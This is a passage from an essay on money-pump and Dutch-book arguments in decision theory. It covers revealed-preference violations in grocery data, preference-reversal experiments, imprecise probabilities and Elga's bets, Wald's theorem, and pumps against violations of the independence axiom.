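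AK's conjecture makes sense only if "preference" means the agent's own ranking. If it means choice, completeness can't fail, and the owner of the egg violates transitivity without losing anything. The correspondent was right that an agent without preferences still does something. But what it does can depend on what it already has, and in that case its choices can be safe from exploitation without forming an ordering.

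### How much a shopper could lose

Economists have tried to measure how much a trader could take from ordinary people by studying what they buy. Suppose a shopper makes T purchases. On occasion t, the list of prices is p(t) and the shopper buys the bundle x(t), which is a list of quantities. The product p(t)·x(t) multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results, so it is the bill. Now suppose an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from differences in price, sells the shopper these bundles at the going prices, and buys the same bundles herself in a different order, σ. Her profit is

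MP = Σ p(t) · (x(t) − x(σ(t))),

where the sum runs over all T occasions. Because she buys and sells the same bundles, her stock ends as it began.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods and two periods, here called weeks:

| Week | Prices | Bundle the shopper buys | Bill | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
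| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | $5 | $4 |

The shopper buys more of whichever good is more expensive. Each week, the arbitrageur sells the shopper that week's bundle for $5 and buys the other week's bundle for $4. She makes $1 a week, or $2 of the $10 the shopper spends in total. Without her, the shopper could have saved the same $2 by buying the two bundles in the opposite order, if they knew both weeks' prices in advance and didn't mind which bundle came first.

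Lanier and colleagues prove that an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs can earn as much per period in the long run as one who foresees every price and purchase, if prices and purchases keep following the same random pattern. This makes her task much easier than that of the dean, who had to know how the candidate reasoned about later offers.

However, a positive sum doesn't always indicate a fault in the shopper's preferences. Suppose someone buys one loaf when bread costs $1, then gets a pay rise and buys three loaves when it costs $2. Buying three loaves at the low price and one at the high price would have saved them $2. But their preferences may still be complete and transitive, since they couldn't afford three loaves before the pay rise. Lanier and colleagues show that the sum is never positive exactly when the purchases fit a quasilinear utility function,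 in which an extra dollar is always worth the same. This shopper's purchases don't fit one, because an extra dollar was worth more to them before the pay rise.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, avoid this problem by counting only pumps that exploit an inconsistency. In their terms, a shopper reveals a weak preference for one bundle over another by buying it when the other cost no more, and a strict preference by buying it when the other cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids any loop of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. This is strong acyclicity applied to purchases. The buyer of bread satisfies it, since only the three loaves are ever revealed to be better. The shopper in the table violates it, because each bundle was cheaper when they bought the other.

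For each loop, their money pump index is the arbitrageur's profit divided by what the shopper spent on the bundles in the loop. For the shopper in the table, it is 20%.

### What households lost at the supermarket

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. The records cover 104 weeks, from June 1991 to June 1993, and contain 103,345 transactions in fourteen categories, mostly foods such as bacon, cereal, coffee and ice cream. To reduce the effect of stockpiling, the researchers combined the purchases into four-week periods, which gave 26 periods and 325 pairs of periods for each household.

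Of the 494 households, 395 violated the axiom in at least one pair of periods. Searching for loops of three or four periods added only one more household. Checking every possible loop was infeasible because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ of them. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using the largest and smallest index for each household, which a computer can find efficiently, and tried this on the same data.

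The violations were common, but exploiting them would have earned little. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. That percentage covers only the periods in a loop. The average household had about three violating pairs, which involve at most six of the 26 periods, so an arbitrageur who exploited all of them would have taken roughly 1 or 2% of a typical household's food bill over the two years. Losses were larger among older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

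The researchers then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain even this much. They had used shelf prices, but about one transaction in seven took place at another price, mainly because of coupons. When they assumed errors as variable as the coupon discounts, none of the violations was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was rational. They had to reduce the assumed variation to a fifth of that level before they could reject the hypothesis for about 5% of the violations.

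This supports the shoppers' rationality less than it may seem to. The test is designed to be conservative about rejecting rationality, as its authors acknowledge, and it assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in each period. The researchers also simulated households that divided their budgets at random. Only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated the axiom, compared with 395 of the real ones. The researchers conclude that random behaviour is a poor benchmark because it can look very close to rational. The result also means that the real violations aren't what we would expect from people who chose their groceries at random.

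Nobody exploited these households. Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur a fictional character and take no side in the debate over whether real arbitrageurs would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market. The index therefore measures how much money a trader could have taken, and we can't tell from the data whether losing it would have made the shoppers more consistent.

### When experimenters ran the pump

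Experimenters took money from subjects in two laboratory studies, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985) and Chu and Chu's *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990). Both studied preference reversals, in which people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose someone prices the riskier gamble at $6 and the safer gamble at $4, yet prefers the safer gamble. An experimenter can sell them the riskier gamble for $6, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. The subject ends up with no gamble and $2 less.

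The two studies differ on whether exploitation stopped people from reversing their preferences. In Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's experiment, the reversals became smaller in money terms, but exploitation did little to make them less frequent. Chu and Chu found that reversals largely disappeared after a few losing rounds. Losing money can therefore teach people to change their answers, at least when the same trade is repeated quickly and they can see how they lost the money. A household that pays 6% too much for cereal and coffee in two separate months doesn't get that feedback.

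Neither experiment is direct evidence about missing preferences, because the subjects had to name prices and make choices. Each of them gave a complete set of answers whether or not they had a complete ranking. Someone with no settled view of how the gambles compare might name a price almost at random, and it might match the price named by someone with a firm but inconsistent view. Once they have committed to trade at those prices, the experimenter can exploit either of them. The correspondent on LessWrong had this situation in mind, and it depends on not letting people decline.

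### Whether the data can separate gaps from cycles

All but one of the households found to violate the axiom did so in at least one pair of periods, and strict preferences, by definition, can't form a two-step cycle. So a single, settled comparison between the two bundles can't explain any of these two-period violations. A gap could. The shopper in the two-week example took one bundle when they could have had the other and a dollar, and later took the other when they could have had the first and a dollar. The owner in the earlier table did the same when they kept the egg instead of taking B+, and the album instead of taking A+.

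The owner lost nothing, because the table describes separate offers, while the shopper ends up with both bundles and could have had them for $2 less. A shopper with a gap in her preferences who knew both weeks' prices could have avoided the loss by planning the two purchases together, without filling the gap. A shopper who didn't learn the second week's prices until that week would have missed the saving through ignorance, as could a shopper with complete preferences.

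A longer cycle of preferences could also be the cause. A supermarket offers far more than two bundles, and a shopper whose preferences form a cycle has no best one, since each is worse than another on the shelves. The shopper might buy different bundles from the cycle on different occasions and so violate the axiom in just two periods. The index is the same whichever the cause.

Changing tastes would produce similar violations. Echenique and colleagues checked this with ice cream, which people want more in summer. If changing tastes caused the violations, pairs of summer and winter periods should have had a higher index than pairs of winter and spring periods. The summer and winter pairs had a lower index, 1.52% against 2.16%. This is evidence against a seasonal change in taste for ice cream, but a household's taste for other products, such as coffee, might change at any time of year.

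Evidence from experiments designed to find cycles is no more decisive. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive preferences, along with other data, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. Cycles are hard to establish because people who face the same choice repeatedly don't always answer the same way. For example, someone might rank X ≻ Y ≻ Z on a third of days, Y ≻ Z ≻ X on another third, and Z ≻ X ≻ Y on the rest. They would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two-thirds of the time each, so their average choices would form a cycle even though their ranking is transitive every day.

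A gap is just as hard to identify from a single choice. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, argues that one-shot choices can't distinguish a gap from a tie, but series of trades can. An agent that trades freely among options it is indifferent between never ends with something worse, but one that trades freely across gaps may. In the *Introduction* to his book, Jamie and Pat are choosing a film, and each tells the other to decide, saying they are indifferent. Mandler doubts this because exact ties are so rare in the standard model of a consumer that we should hardly ever meet one, yet people have this conversation all the time.

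In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects could select several options from a menu. In one treatment they had to choose, and in another they were free not to. The researchers compared each subject's decisions with three models that allow stable preferences to contain ties, gaps or both. Together, the models explained nearly 60% of the subjects well, with different models fitting different people. Many subjects' preferences included a fair number of ties, so the lack of a strict preference between two options does not always mean there is a gap.

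Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also compared people who had to choose with people who could defer, and found that the choices people made when they could defer were more consistent. We would expect this if some apparent irrationality comes from forcing people to answer questions on which they have no view. The researchers suggest that such experiments can help separate hesitation from real irrationality. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) presents tests for whether someone's choices fit an incomplete ranking, including when the observer sees only some of the options the person would have accepted.

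None of these methods works on the supermarket records, which show what people bought but not whether they hesitated or what else they would have been equally willing to buy. A better test would record what a person already has, offer them each exchange in turn, and let them decline. Someone with the candidate's cyclic preferences would accept each exchange if they considered it on its own. Someone with a gap in their preferences who keeps to the status quo would refuse the exchanges they can't judge. But if they decided those exchanges by tossing a coin, the experimenter would have to repeat the offers many times to tell their choices from a cycle.

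## Bets against an agent's beliefs

In the experiments on preference reversals, people had to name a price for each gamble, and the experimenters took money from them by trading at those prices. Decades earlier, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had independently claimed that similar trades would take money from an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. They said such an agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

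An agent that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the agent also gives no rain a probability of 0.6, it should regard 60 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A trader can then sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* gives the same example with probabilities of 0.51, where the agent pays $1.02 for a guaranteed $1.

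If the agent gives each a probability of 0.4 instead, the trader buys the tickets from it. The agent receives 80 cents for the pair and has to pay out $1, so again it loses 20 cents.

A trader can also exploit subtler mistakes in an agent's probabilities. Suppose it can't both rain and snow tomorrow, and the agent assigns probability 0.3 to rain, 0.2 to snow and 0.6 to one or the other. The agent pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains or snows, and sells separate $1 tickets on rain and on snow for 50 cents in total. If it rains or snows, the agent collects $1 on the first ticket and pays out $1 on one of the others. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The agent loses 10 cents in either case.

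### The theorem and its converse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes each bet by two numbers, a stake S and a betting quotient q. The buyer pays qS and receives S if the proposition is true, for a net gain of S − qS, and otherwise loses qS. A negative stake makes the buyer the seller. According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients loses money in every case. The axioms are that no probability is below 0, that a certain truth has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

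The converse is that an agent whose quotients obey the axioms is safe from any such set. As *Dutch book arguments and consistency* notes, this is easy to show with expected values. If q is the probability of the proposition, the bet has an expected value of

q(S − qS) + (1 − q)(−qS) = 0.

Any finite set of these bets therefore also has an expected value of 0. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no finite set of these bets can guarantee a loss. Without the converse, the theorem would be a poor argument for obeying the axioms, because agents that obeyed them might be just as exposed to guaranteed losses.

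Neither result covers changes of belief. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that if an agent's new degrees of belief are also probabilities, no set of bets based on them alone is a Dutch book, however the agent arrived at them. David Lewis used bets placed at different times to argue that an agent should plan to update by conditioning. After learning some evidence E, an agent that conditions gives each proposition the probability it previously gave that proposition on the assumption of E.

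Talbott (2008) gives an example with three wagers, which we can put in terms of the weather. An agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the barometer falling tonight and 0.5 to rain tomorrow if it falls. But the agent plans to raise its probability of rain to 0.6 if the barometer does fall. The trader makes three trades:

- Tonight he sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls.
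- Tonight he also buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, with both sides getting their money back if the barometer doesn't fall.
- If the barometer falls, he sells the agent a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents.

If the barometer doesn't fall, the agent loses the 2 cents. If it falls, the two tickets on rain cancel out but cost the agent 10 cents, and the ticket on the barometer gains it 8 cents, so the agent still loses 2 cents.

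The trader has to know the agent's plan before the evidence comes in, because the plan determines which side he takes in the two wagers on rain. If the agent planned to lower its probability below 0.5, he would switch sides on those two wagers but not on the one on the barometer. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) says that the theorems about updating need substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire.

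### Beliefs and preferences among outcomes

All these results concern an agent that wants money and values every dollar equally. They constrain the probabilities it assigns to events such as rain, but not how it ranks eggs, albums or contracts. The dean's candidate could assign coherent probabilities to every event and still have cyclic preferences, and so would still pay the $20. The owner of the egg could also have coherent probabilities and be unable to rank the egg against the album. The LessWrong commenter asked for a set of bets against an agent whose only fault is incompleteness, and a Dutch book of this kind does not provide one.

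Whether an agent's beliefs expose it to exploitation also depends on its willingness to bet. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that Dutch book arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences. Someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a probability of 0.6 but never gambles won't lose 20 cents to the trader, even though their beliefs are still odd.

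### One price for buying and selling

Although the theorem doesn't restrict preferences among outcomes, the argument built on it assumes that preferences between bets and sums of money are complete. The agent that gave 0.4 to both rain and no rain lost money only because it would buy or sell each ticket at the same price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that de Finetti in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. This rules out any price at which the agent has no view about whether the money or the ticket is better.

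An agent with a preferential gap might buy the ticket on rain for up to 30 cents and sell it for 60 cents or more, but do neither at 45 cents. If it also buys the ticket on no rain for up to 40 cents and sells it for 70 cents or more, the trader can't use either of his earlier schemes. If he sells the agent both tickets, he collects at most 70 cents and has to pay out $1, and if he buys both, he pays at least $1.30 and collects $1.

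C. A. B. Smith questioned de Finetti's assumption in 1961, and P. M. Williams developed a theory without it in 1975. As *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains, Williams asked the agent only whether it would accept a given gamble, not what price it would put on it. The statistician Peter Walley then built a full theory of separate buying and selling prices in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. An agent's buying price for a gamble f, written b(f) here, is the upper limit of what it would pay for f. Its prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ, in which a gamble may appear more than once,

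max over outcomes ω of Σ [fᵢ(ω) − b(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

So if the agent buys everything on the list at its own buying prices, there must be at least one outcome in which it doesn't lose overall. If there are infinitely many outcomes, a least upper bound replaces the maximum. The condition also covers selling, because selling f for a price is the same as buying −f for minus that price.

Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives an example in which a game-show contestant called Jack draws a ball from an urn. The host offers him two prizes that depend on its colour:

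| | Green | Red | Black | Jack's buying price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | €10,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Second prize | €0 | €5,000 | €9,000 | €5,500 |
| Both prizes | €10,000 | €10,000 | €9,000 | €10,500 |
| Jack's net result | −€500 | −€500 | −€1,500 | |

The largest number in the last row is negative, so Jack's prices fail the condition. If he lowers his price for the second prize to €4,000, he pays €9,000 for both. He then gains €1,000 if the ball is green or red and breaks even if it is black.

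Suppose Jack also refuses to sell the second prize for less than €6,000. His prices still avoid sure loss, but they are inconsistent. Buying the first prize for €5,000 gains him €5,000 on green, nothing on red, and loses him €5,000 on black. Selling the second prize for €5,000 would give him the same results on green and red, but lose him only €4,000 on black. He accepts the first deal but refuses the second, which is never worse. Walley's stronger condition, coherence, rules this out. So even in the theory of betting, an agent's prices can be inconsistent without exposing the agent to a certain loss.

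In a counterpart of the Dutch book theorem, an agent's buying prices are coherent exactly when there is a set of probability functions for which each price is the bet's lowest expected value. The agent that buys the rain ticket at 30 cents and sells it at 60 acts as if the probability of rain were anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The set plays the same role as the several utility functions that represent an agent with gaps in its preferences, except that its functions assign different probabilities. The encyclopedia's supplement describes the premises of this theorem as less demanding and more reasonable than de Finetti's.

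Bookmakers also use Walley's condition. Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes (2019) treat a bookmaker's odds as a set of gambles that the bookmaker will accept. Customers can find a combination of bets that guarantees them a gain if and only if this set fails to avoid sure loss.

The condition protects an agent only if the agent refuses trades between its two prices. Suppose the agent is willing to buy or sell at any price between 30 and 60 cents. It may then buy the rain ticket for 55 cents and sell it back for 35, losing 20 cents whether or not it rains. Bossert and Suzumura disagreed with Gustafsson about this same question of whether an agent will trade when it has no preference.

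As with the egg and the album, treating a gap in the agent's preferences as indifference makes them complete but can make them intransitive. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare two ways of ranking options with a set of probability functions. The first ranks one option at least as good as another only if every function in the set does, which gives a transitive ranking that may be incomplete. The second requires only one function to do so, which gives a complete ranking that may not be transitive.

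### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that rationality does require a single probability. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is natural to say that no exact number is the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and that a range such as 10% to 80% fits the evidence better. Elga's argument against such ranges uses two bets, on rain for example:

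| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dry bet | −$10 | +$15 |
| Rain bet | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Someone offers the agent the dry bet, then offers the rain bet immediately after the agent decides. The agent knows this in advance, cares only about money, and won't change its mind about the weather in between. If r is its probability of rain, the dry bet has an expected value of 15 − 25r dollars and the rain bet 25r − 10. The dry bet's expected value is positive when r is below 0.6 and the rain bet's when r is above 0.4, so an agent with a single probability always takes at least one bet.

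If the agent's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of the dry bet runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of the rain bet from −$7.50 to $10. It seems the agent may refuse either bet, and so may refuse both and pass up a guaranteed $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would do this. He admits that he has no further argument for it and asks readers to imagine such an agent.

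He then considers rules that would stop an agent with a range from refusing both bets:

- **Bet by the midpoint.** The agent acts as if its probability were 45%. Elga objects that if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it shouldn't fix an exact price either.
- **Narrow the range.** Refusing the dry bet shrinks the range to 60–80%, so the agent takes the rain bet. But then someone who puts on a rain poncho should become more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes tells them nothing about the weather.
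- **Follow a plan.** An agent that refuses the dry bet plans to take the rain bet and does so. Elga sees no more reason for a general rule against breaking plans than for one against breaking mirrors.
- **Judge the sequence.** Each refusal is permissible, but the pair is not. Elga adapted this proposal partly from the rule of Brian Weatherson's after which Thornley named his Caprice Rule.

Elga rejects the last two using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. The rain bet offers her the same gains and losses whether she has just refused the dry bet or never heard of it. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept the rain bet in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other. This argument relies on decision-tree separability, which Gustafsson also used against the owner of the egg.

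The same reply is available here. Sally has no preference between taking the rain bet and refusing it, so she can decide based on her earlier refusal without acting against her preferences. Elga's main premise also supports doing this. The premise is that refusing both bets is foolish, and if that is right, Sally has a reason to keep track of whether she is about to do so.

### Replies that keep imprecise probabilities

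Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, accepted that an agent may refuse both bets and saw this as a consequence of allowing indeterminate probabilities at all. Others deny that this follows. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's argument fails if imprecise probabilities are a case of vagueness.

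Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga valued each bet separately. An agent that knows both bets are coming should consider what it will do about one when deciding on the other. Whether this helps depends on the agent's rule for choosing. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, repeats the calculation for permissive rules, under which a choice is acceptable if it is best on at least one probability in the range. Looking ahead makes no difference under these rules, because the agent can't predict what it will do about the rain bet and may still refuse both.

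Looking ahead does help an agent that follows maximin, the rule of choosing whatever has the highest minimum expected value. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend this rule against Elga. Mahtani sets out the calculation for the second choice:

| What the agent did about the dry bet | Minimum if it takes the rain bet | Minimum if it refuses the rain bet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | $5 | −$5 |
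| Refused it | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent would take the rain bet if it had accepted the dry one, and refuse it otherwise. Its first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not refute this rule, but adds that the rule has surprising results in other cases, sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

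But an agent that follows maximin has complete preferences between bets, even though its probabilities are imprecise. The rule ranks all bets by their minimum expected value across the agent's range of probabilities. The agent's success with Elga's bets therefore doesn't show whether incomplete preferences are safe.

Mahtani objects to this reply for a different reason, claiming that people with imprecise probabilities bet unpredictably. Someone who has only glimpsed a large jar of sweets might say yes or no on a whim when asked whether it contains at least 150, and she thinks people would treat many bets on the weather the same way. If they can't predict what they will do about the rain bet, they can't use the table. This is a good objection to maximin as a description of ordinary people, but an agent that reliably follows the rule can predict its own choices. Mahtani also finds that planning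 and judging sequences withstand her objection, since either can allow whims in general but rule them out when the agent faces a known series of bets. She leaves open whether they withstand Elga's.

### Whether forgoing a gain is exploitation

An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets ends with exactly what it had, and the person who offered them is $5 better off than if the agent had accepted both. By the definition used so far, the agent has followed a dominated plan, but no trader has exploited it. In Petersen's terms, it may be unexploitable without being opportunistic. The same was true of the owner who kept the plain egg in the single-sweetening tree.

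The difference can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose Sally already holds both bets, which together guarantee her $5. The trader offers to cancel the dry bet and then the rain bet, at no charge. After the first cancellation, she would hold only the rain bet, which she can't rank against either $5 or nothing using her probabilities. She may therefore agree to the second cancellation too, which leaves her with nothing, and the trader no longer owes her the $5. This is the single-souring tree with a certain $5 as the egg, the rain bet as the album, and nothing as the soured egg.

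This time Sally does lose money, although her preferences allow the loss but don't require it. If she trades what she has only for something she strictly prefers, she keeps her $5 here but fails to gain it when she starts without the bets. The Caprice Rule prevents both the loss and the missed gain. So Elga's case shows that an agent with preference gaps needs a rule connecting its choices, as the owner of the egg did, but not that it needs a single probability.

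### Wald's complete class theorem

People also support expected utility theory with a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about policies, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. A policy is dominated in Wald's sense if another policy does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the simplest version, with finitely many states, observations and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

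The umbrella example shows how this works. Suppose there is no forecast to observe, and someone can also wear a thin raincoat:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |
| Wear the raincoat | 2 | 7 |
| Toss a coin between taking and leaving the umbrella | 3 | 8 |

The coin toss does better than the raincoat in both kinds of weather, so the raincoat is dominated. It also isn't the best choice at any probability of rain. Taking the umbrella is best when the probability of rain is at least 0.4, and leaving it at home is best when the probability is 0.4 or less.

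We can show why this holds in general by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different states. Because the agent may randomise, the points fill a region without dents or holes. An undominated policy lies on the edge of this region, since no available point is at least as good in every state and better in one. We can therefore draw a straight line (or a plane, with more states) that touches the region at that point and has the rest of the region on or below it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the states, and these weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities.

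The proof can't start until every outcome has a number, so that each policy is a point. That already requires a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, and Wald's theorem then adds the probabilities. For the owner of the egg there is no such number, and the conclusion can fail. Suppose the weather determines what the owner can choose from, and they adopt this policy:

| Weather | Available options | Owner's choice |
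|---|---|---|
| Rain | Egg (A), or album plus a dollar (B+) | A |
| Dry | Album (B), or egg plus a dollar (A+) | B |

The owner has no preference between the two options in either kind of weather, so no other policy dominates this one in Wald's sense. But no utility function consistent with the owner's preferences can explain the policy, whatever positive probabilities we assign to the two kinds of weather. The owner made the same two choices when keeping whatever they already had, and no utility function that is higher for B+ than for B and higher for A+ than for A can fit both choices.

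The owner can still find fault with this policy before knowing the weather. Suppose they think rain and dry weather are equally likely and use their auction and family scores. The policy averages 7 on both scores, while the opposite policy, which takes the extra dollar in either weather, averages 8 on both, so the Caprice Rule excludes the owner's policy. If the owner compares average scores in this way and may randomise, Wald's reasoning applies again, with the two scores in place of the two states. Any policy the rule doesn't exclude maximises some weighted sum of the average auction and family scores. But those weights describe only that choice, and the owner can choose as if by different weights in the next problem.

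## Exploitation of agents whose preferences are complete and transitive

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can still pay a trader for something it could have kept for free. This happens when its preferences over lotteries violate independence, meaning that mixing the same third lottery into two others changes which of the two it prefers.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people seem to violate the axiom. Each lottery pays a prize that depends on which of three events occurs:

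| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because L₁ is certain. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because both will probably pay nothing and L₄ has the bigger prize. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so it cancels when we compare expected utilities. L₁ therefore has a higher expected utility than L₂ only if 0.11 × u($1M) is greater than 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0), and the same condition determines whether L₃ has a higher expected utility than L₄. So no utility function can rank L₁ above L₂ and also L₄ above L₃.

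These preferences can be complete and transitive. Suppose an agent scores a lottery by squaring its chance of winning at least $1M, squaring its chance of winning $5M, and adding the two. L₁ scores 1, L₂ scores 0.9901, L₃ scores 0.0121 and L₄ scores 0.02, so the agent has both of Allais's preferences. Because every lottery over these prizes gets a single number, the agent's ranking of them is complete and transitive. This scoring rule is a simple case of Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, one of several theories that the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* lists as relaxing independence.

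### The Independence Money Pump

Suppose this agent owns $1M. A trader offers to go away if the agent pays $1,000. If the agent refuses, there is an 89% chance that nothing more happens and an 11% chance that the trader offers to swap the $1M for a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

```
Node 1 --- pay $1,000 ---> $999,000
   |
 refuse
   |
Chance --- 89% ---> $1M
   |
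  11%
   |
Node 2 --- refuse ---> $1M
   |
 accept
   |
 the gamble
```

At node 2 the gamble scores 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and the $1M scores 1, so the agent would accept the gamble. Refusing at node 1 therefore gives it L₂, a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing, which scores 0.9901. If $999,000 scores 0.999, the agent does better by paying at node 1. It then pays $1,000, although it could have kept the full $1M by refusing at both nodes.

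*Money-Pump Arguments* generalizes the pump to any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. Here X is the gamble, and Y and Z are both $1M. Someone with Allais's preferences might instead prefer the certain $1M to the gamble. The trader then starts them with L₄. If the 11% event occurs, the trader offers to swap the gamble they then hold for $1M. They would accept, so refusing to pay at node 1 amounts to choosing L₃. Because they prefer L₄ to L₃, they pay to keep L₄.

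The argument has the same six premises as the argument against cycles, including backward induction and decision-tree separability, except that it requires a different series of offers to be possible. The premises include neither completeness nor transitivity. So anyone who condemns cyclic preferences because of the upfront pump has the same reason to condemn this agent, whose preferences are complete and transitive.

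Some people with Allais's preferences may be indifferent between the $1M and the gamble, or unable to compare them. Gustafsson describes another money pump for them. The agent holds a ticket that turns into L₃ if a coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. The trader offers to go away for $10. If the agent refuses, the trader tosses the coin and then offers to swap L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁, for $20. The agent would accept either swap, so refusing the first offer leads to an even chance of L₄ or L₁, less $20. Apart from the payment, both this and the original ticket give a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent therefore pays $10 to keep the original ticket rather than end up paying $20 for the same chances.

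This pump works only if the agent also prefers the cheaper of two tickets with the same chances of the same prizes. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

The same design works on some agents with imprecise probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer winning $100 on red to winning it on black, but prefer winning it on black or yellow to winning it on red or yellow. An agent that follows maximin, the rule that survived Elga's two bets, has these preferences too, because the chance of black could be as low as zero and the chance of red or yellow as low as one third. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays on red or yellow if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. The later swaps would turn this into a ticket on black or yellow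 after heads, or on red after tails. Whatever colour is drawn, the ticket has a one in two chance of paying $100 with or without the swaps, so the agent pays the smaller fee at the start.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, had already argued against both sets of preferences. In that paper's decision tree, the agent follows a dominated plan but doesn't pay for something it could have kept.

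### The version of independence that the theorem needs

The Independence Money Pump shows only that mixing in a third lottery shouldn't reverse a preference. The axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also forbids the preference from turning into a tie or a gap, and Gustafsson proved that the weaker condition can't take its place in the theorem. The extra cases need extra premises:

| An agent with X ≻ Y, once Z is mixed into both | What the argument adds to the six premises |
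|---|---|
| Prefers the mixture with Y | Nothing |
| Is indifferent between the mixtures | Transitivity, and a principle that making one prize worse makes a lottery worse |
| Has a gap between the mixtures | Completeness |

An agent that judges a lottery only by its worst prize belongs in the second row. It prefers $2M to $1M, but is indifferent once each comes with a 1% chance of nothing. Gustafsson turns such a tie into a reversal by introducing X−, a slightly worse version of X that the agent still prefers to Y. If making a prize worse makes a lottery worse, the agent prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with X−. It is indifferent between the mixtures with X and Y, so by transitivity it also prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X−. But it prefers X− to Y, so mixing reverses its preference, and the trader can run the pump.

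The agent that considers only the worst prize escapes, because it doesn't think that lowering the $2M prize makes the lottery worse. It might still trade the $2M lottery for the $1M one if offered, since its preferences, like those of the egg's owner, permit the loss but don't require it.

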